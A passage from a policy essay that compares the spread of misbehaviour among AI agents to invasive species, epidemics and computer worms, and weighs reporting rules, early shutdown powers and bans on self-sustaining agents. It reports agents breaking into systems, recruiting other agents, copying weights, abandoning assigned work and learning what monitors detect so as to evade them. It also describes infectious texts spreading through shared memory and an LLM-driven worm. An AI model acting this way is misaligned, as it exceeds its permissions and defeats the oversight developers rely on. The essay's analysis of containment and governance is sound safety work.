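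Copying the Australian deed directly would be a mistake. It mostly compensates growers who didn't bring in the pest, whereas an AI developer has usually built and trained the agents that misbehave. Paying the developer for interrupted training would weaken its incentive to be careful. It would be better to compensate people like the wiki's moderator, who may notice strange behaviour first and gain nothing by spending a weekend documenting it. Developers could pay into a fund for them in advance, as Stone and Stone proposed for abandoned machines.

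Developers need a different reason to report. In terms of the formula for growers, the government could lower the cost of reporting without paying developers, by reducing penalties for those that come forward early, and could raise *q*, the chance of discovery, by sending in auditors. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. That would give them a strong reason to prevent such incidents, but it could also tempt them to hide any that the victim hadn't traced to them, unless early reporters paid less.

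### The case against early powers

False alarms are probably the best argument against giving officials these powers. Companies that test AI systems' hacking skills will see many serious-looking alerts that turn out to be false. If one alert a week led to a two-day halt, testing would stop for two days in every seven. A one-hour pause for each alert would stop it for less than 1% of the time. So the argument is much stronger against long shutdowns than against short ones that end automatically unless somebody finds further evidence. It also suggests that the company's own staff should make the first decision, under rules agreed in advance, because a regulator that may have to wait 72 hours for a report can't keep up with agents that recruit 53 others in three hours.

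Early powers could also prevent useful research. Developers can't study how a behaviour spreads without letting it spread somewhere, and a rule that treated every such experiment as an incident would push companies to run fewer of them. Exempting closed experiments, provided they stay closed, would meet much of this objection. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to look less hard for risks if it only has to report what its risk assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. Setting one would help. In UVA Darden's article, Laseter similarly fears that badly designed regulations would discourage voluntary reports and leave the government knowing less.

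A government could also use AI safety as a pretext for protectionism and keep out foreign models, much as Japan's apple rules kept out foreign fruit along with a disease. The two companies that the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate are both American. There is no evidence that their nationality is the reason, and both had admitted to break-ins. But Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and does not itself require the Commission to look for better evidence while one is in force. Adding the last two conditions of Article 5.7 would make the power harder to abuse and give developers some assurance that a precaution taken on thin evidence wouldn't become permanent by default.

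Large firms might also use the rules to their advantage, because they can afford the lawyers and safety staff to get a model approved and a small competitor may not be able to. California tries to avoid this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. That protects small firms but leaves a gap, since a behaviour can spread through small models too. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A simple duty to report unfamiliar behaviour that spreads would cost a small company little, and could apply to everyone. Approval before release costs far more, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

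## Where does the comparison break down?

Many biosecurity methods rely on physical limits. For example, ants have to travel to reach a new city, and buried seeds eventually die. But AI behaviours can reach distant systems in seconds, and a saved copy doesn't age. However, companies can control their agents in ways that park rangers can't control plants.

### Distance

The spongy moth programme can set its traps just ahead of the moth's front, but developers can't copy this method because AI behaviours don't spread along a front. If each of 1,000 agents can message ten others chosen at random, a behaviour usually needs only three or four steps to reach any of them, or one step if they all use the same file store. Agents this connected also lack the natural isolation that made eradication so successful on islands.

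People can build boundaries between AI agents, however, and some testing tools already have them. Wu and colleagues found that one tool, Inspect, can generate environments with no network, and that the shopping tasks in another, τ-bench, start each trial with fresh data. But in WebArena, agents may use the same accounts on the same websites, so one agent could leave something for another that runs hours later.

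These boundaries can be useful even if they leak. Suppose a company divides 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten, and each affected group passes a behaviour on to an average of *m* other groups. If *m* is below one, a single affected group leads to an average of about 1/(1 − *m*) affected groups, including itself. That is two groups, or at most 20 agents, if *m* is 0.5, and ten groups if *m* is 0.9. But useful discoveries can't easily cross the boundaries either.

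Boundaries don't help against a behaviour that starts in many groups at once. Agents that run on the same model and face the same impossible task may independently invent the same trick. This may be why two separate groups of OpenAI's agents began building message boards within a day of each other. A behaviour in a model's weights also reaches every copy of the model on the day of its release, whereas a species has to reach each island separately.

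### Exact copies

If 70% of a weed's buried seeds survive each year, about 3% are left after ten years and fewer than 0.1% after 20. A text file can last unchanged for as long as somebody keeps it, so years without a detection are much weaker evidence of eradication for AI than for weeds. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some shared memory systems store incoming text word for word, so an infectious text can spread without persuading any agent to copy it. A developer that trains a habit out of a model can also bring it back by restoring an old version of the weights.

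Preventing agents from reaching any remaining copies is therefore a more realistic goal than declaring that none exist. Chassang recommends tracking the files that a rogue agent created or opened, and making them inaccessible to other agents. This is usually better than deleting the files, since investigators may need them as evidence.

Exact copying also makes part of the search easier. Once staff have one copy of an infectious text, software can find every identical copy in the files it can read, whereas no trap catches every moth. Staff still need other methods to find reworded versions.

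### Agents and people who plan

AI agents can read about the tests people set for them, as OpenAI's agents had done, while insects can evolve resistance to a poison but can't read about a trap. So an error rate measured on AI agents may not last. A trap that catches 90% of moths this year will probably do about as well next year, but a monitor that catches 90% of cheating may do much worse once agents learn what it detects.

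Chassang suggests a precaution from medicine. The World Health Organization classes some antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, partly so that bacteria have little chance to adapt to them. AI developers could similarly keep the models they use for monitoring ahead of the ones they release widely. This would probably help, but developers would have to hold back their best products while competitors sold theirs.

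Other measures depend less on agents' ignorance. An agent without a network connection can't send messages over a network, even if it knows why the connection is missing. Random inspections also remain somewhat useful, because an agent that knows staff review one run in 20 may still not know which runs they will review.

Because agents can reason, developers can also explain the danger to them, an option weed managers don't have. The short warning in agents' soul files worked this way.

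People can also spread AI on purpose. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball describes meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can't be dangerous. Deliberate release is a familiar problem in biosecurity. In *Conceptual and Ethical Considerations in Invasion Science*, Haubrock, Parker and colleagues mention Buddhists who free captive animals as a religious practice.

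Import checks do little against someone who wants an organism to spread, but the organism still needs food and a suitable climate. Similarly, a released agent needs computing power, and Ball calls the cost of this the only intrinsic limit on the agent's copying. Monitoring the supply of computing power therefore makes sense, and Ball thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of it anonymously.

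### Powers that weed managers lack

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can stop every copy at once and restart them later if the alarm was false. It can record every message that passes through its systems, so staff can trace a behaviour from one agent to the next instead of inferring its route from scattered finds. It can also retrain the model, which is like changing the nature of a weed. Companies lose some of these powers when they publish a model's weights:

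| Power | Over a weed | Over a hosted model | Over published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every copy at once | No | Yes | No, only the copies on one's own machines |
| Record every contact | No | Yes, within the company's systems | No, each operator sees only its own part |
| Change how it behaves | Hardly ever | Yes, by retraining and replacing it | Only in new versions, while old copies remain |
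| Prevent further release | Partly | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | No |

These powers weaken the case for long debates before a first response because, unlike felling an orchard, pausing a hosted model for an hour is reversible. But they help only if somebody uses them, and OpenAI was slow to do so. A company would also find it harder to halt a product that thousands of businesses depend on than to halt a research model.

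Published weights are more like an imported plant, because their developer can't take them back. Screening before release therefore matters much more for them than for hosted models. Ball argues that banning open models wouldn't prevent self-sustaining agents, and that people may need more open models to defend themselves. Ball may be right about defence, but nobody could recall a harmful model after its weights were published.

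### Would epidemiology be a better guide?

Epidemiologists study how diseases pass between hosts, and their methods suit AI agents in several ways. Wu and colleagues classify each agent's session as susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. If all agents are alike, their reproduction number is

*R* = (λ/γ) × *q*,

where λ is the rate at which an affected agent exposes others, γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or staff isolate them, and *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the behaviour. An affected agent therefore stays active for an average time of 1/γ. If it exposes four others an hour, stays active for half an hour and has a 55% chance of convincing each one, *R* is 1.1. If staff isolate it after 20 minutes, *R* falls to 0.73. This formula shows how fast a response has to be, which invasion records seldom do.

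The model also shows why making the first case rare isn't enough. If agents each have a one in a million chance of inventing a bad strategy at each decision, and together they make a million independent decisions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will invent it.

In this model, an agent that staff have reset can adopt the behaviour again, so recovery gives no lasting immunity. In the simplest model of such an infection, an outbreak with *R* above one settles with a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population affected. If *R* is 2, half of all agents are affected at any time. The behaviour won't die out on its own the way measles does in a town where most people have had it, so precautions have to stay in place.

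Epidemiologists also measure how unevenly a disease spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies their methods to simulated populations of agents and finds that a few agents do most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

When a few adopters do most of the spreading, outbreaks are rarer but grow faster. If *R* is 1.5 and every adopter is equally inclined to spread the behaviour, one adopter has about a 58% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. If spread is about as uneven as in some estimates for COVID-19, the chance is only about 12%. A run of failed outbreaks, like those on Moltbook, is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Finding and isolating the few heavy spreaders could also greatly reduce the spread.

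Before an outbreak, epidemiology is less useful than invasive species management. Epidemiology usually deals with a disease that everybody wants to get rid of, whereas an AI developer often has to decide whether to admit something that may be useful. Plant inspectors have long made that kind of decision, including when only a small share of the plants they screen would prove harmful. Records of past invasions are also a better guide to when to give up on removal.

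### Or computer security?

Computer security is the best guide when a model steals passwords, breaks into a server or copies its own weights. Its methods, such as limiting permissions, separating networks and checking who sent a message, would have blocked much of what OpenAI's agents did. They help less when an agent gives bad advice over an approved channel and another agent follows it, because nobody has broken in and there may be no faulty code to repair.

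Computer attacks also have a long record of spreading quickly and globally. In *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) explain that a few pieces of software run on most connected machines, so one flaw can expose millions of them, and attackers have exploited such flaws within minutes. Infected machines can then lie dormant for years. The paper compares this lack of variety to a monoculture in farming and recommends more diverse software.

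Model diversity could help contain AI behaviours too. If *R* is 1.5 among agents that all run on one model, replacing half of them at random with agents that resist the behaviour would cut it to 0.75. A mixed population is therefore less likely to fail all at once. But the replacements might be susceptible to some other behaviour, so the owner has to test every model in the population.

Madhavapeddy and colleagues also imagine computers that scan their neighbours, then isolate infected ones or break in to repair them. They present this as a thought experiment, partly because a computer doing this couldn't easily tell a pacemaker from a light bulb. The approach has the same risk as biological control.

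Patching known flaws may also become less effective. In 2026 researchers demonstrated a worm that runs a language model on the machines it takes over and uses it to generate a different attack for each target. Patching one flaw would not be enough to stop such a worm, so defenders would also have to limit what an intruder could reach and watch for unusual behaviour, much as biosecurity agencies control pathways as well as individual pests.

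### Is being new a sign of being harmful?

Some ecologists question whether biosecurity should treat foreign species as suspect at all. Nineteen of them argued in 2011 that managers should judge species by their effects and pay much less attention to their origins. One of their examples was tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and Africa that American agencies had fought for 70 years, partly because people thought it wasted water. Researchers later found that it uses about as much water as native plants, and an endangered bird now prefers to nest in it. The insect thought to be killing the most trees in North America in 2011 was a native beetle.

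Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied on behalf of 141 scientists that this argument attacked a position hardly anyone held. Managers already concentrated on harmful species and weren't trying to eradicate useful non-native ones such as wheat. The more important objection was that calling a newcomer harmless can be a bad mistake, because some species do serious damage only decades after their introduction, as the shrub Brazilian pepper did in Florida.

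Both sides would judge a well-studied species by its effects. They differ mainly over newcomers whose effects nobody knows. Simberloff has the better case here, because origin is useful evidence when there is little else. In a letter printed alongside Simberloff's, Manuel Lerdau and Jacob Wickham gave the example of the red turpentine beetle, which attacks only weakened trees in its native North America but kills healthy ones in China. They attributed the difference partly to a lack of familiar predators and diseases in China.

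Data on effects also support some suspicion. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* covers large mammals living outside their native range and reports that only 405 of their 2,021 recorded effects on native wildlife (20%) were positive. But a count of effects doesn't show what share of species are harmful, and researchers may be more likely to look for damage than for benefits.

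A more recent dispute is about that kind of bias. Pereyra and colleagues (2024) examined the introductions of 300 papers on the effects of non-native species and rated 66% of them negative. *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science* (2024) rejects the conclusion that this casts doubt on the whole field, and calls the ratings subjective. The objection is sound, because an introduction normally explains why a problem matters and is little evidence of whether the results are right. The review *The impacts of biological invasions* reports that stock introductions stressing harm may influence how researchers interpret their results, but that such language has become less common.

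Haubrock and colleagues are more worried about incentives. Researchers compete for grants, which may encourage them to describe invasions as alarming or unsolvable, and they often call a species "invasive" without evidence of harm. Haubrock and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that funding has this effect comes from related fields. Their best example of why labels matter is the redclaw crayfish, an Australian species that damages fishing nets and may threaten native wildlife, but also provides poor communities with protein and income.

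Being new is an even weaker sign of harm among AI behaviours than among species, because much of what agents pass on to one another is useful, such as bug fixes, shortcuts and ways of organising their work. A company that blocked every unfamiliar habit would lose most of the benefit of having agents work together, so newness alone justifies a closer look at a habit but not its removal.

A pleasant message can still have a harmful effect. In one run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with a coding job stopped doing it, took up the welfare of whales and began to plan a map of underwater listening stations. The team also noticed that its evolved texts often used similar language about consciousness, resonance and echoes, whatever their message. A filter for these words would block many harmless conversations and miss any infectious text that avoided them.

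AI researchers, like invasion scientists, are tempted to exaggerate, because an experiment in which a behaviour spreads makes a better paper than one in which nothing happens. Companies have the opposite incentive when they report on their own products. These incentives don't prove that a finding is wrong, but they are reasons to also publish experiments in which the behaviour fails to spread.

### Would a ban on self-sustaining agents backfire?

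*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu, Zhao and colleagues, is also about the self-sustaining agents that Ball expects. Ball opposes a total ban on them because they have to pay for computing power, and any that survived a ban would turn to crime to earn the money, much as banning drugs handed the trade to criminals. Ball would rather identify every agent and blacklist only the criminal ones.

Legal incentives may not work on AI. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. It also quotes Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, who says that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

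Ball has a partial answer, because an agent that pays its own bills does have money to lose. The essay that Marginal Revolution describes explores the related idea of requiring such agents to hold a certain amount of capital. But an agent that expects punishment could move its money and start a new copy with no criminal record. Ball considers blacklisting every self-sustaining agent that runs on the same model as an offender, but this would also punish lawful agents and push them out of honest work, which Ball wants to avoid.

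A more serious difficulty is that Ball's scheme needs the same kind of enforcement as a ban. To blacklist an agent, cloud companies and banks have to recognise it and refuse to deal with it. If they can do that reliably, they can also enforce most of a ban, and if they can't, a blacklisted agent can return under another name. Ball's scheme does have the advantage of giving lawful agents a reason to register, which would make unregistered ones easier to spot. But agents that steal their computing power would have no need to register under either system.

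A ban could also reduce crime even if every remaining agent were a criminal. If there would be 1,000 self-sustaining agents without a ban and a tenth of them would commit crimes, there would be 100 criminals. A ban that left only 80 agents would reduce that number, but one that left 200 would double it. Ball admits to being very uncertain about how many such agents there will be and how many will turn to crime, so the argument shows only that a ban might backfire.

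The answer may also change over time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that strong measures can be easier to justify early, even on limited information, just as closing borders does more good before a pandemic has spread. A ban imposed while self-sustaining agents are rare would stop few of them from doing lawful work, and would mainly deter people who might release them. If they became common and many did useful jobs, a ban would be harder to enforce and Ball's case against it would be much stronger.
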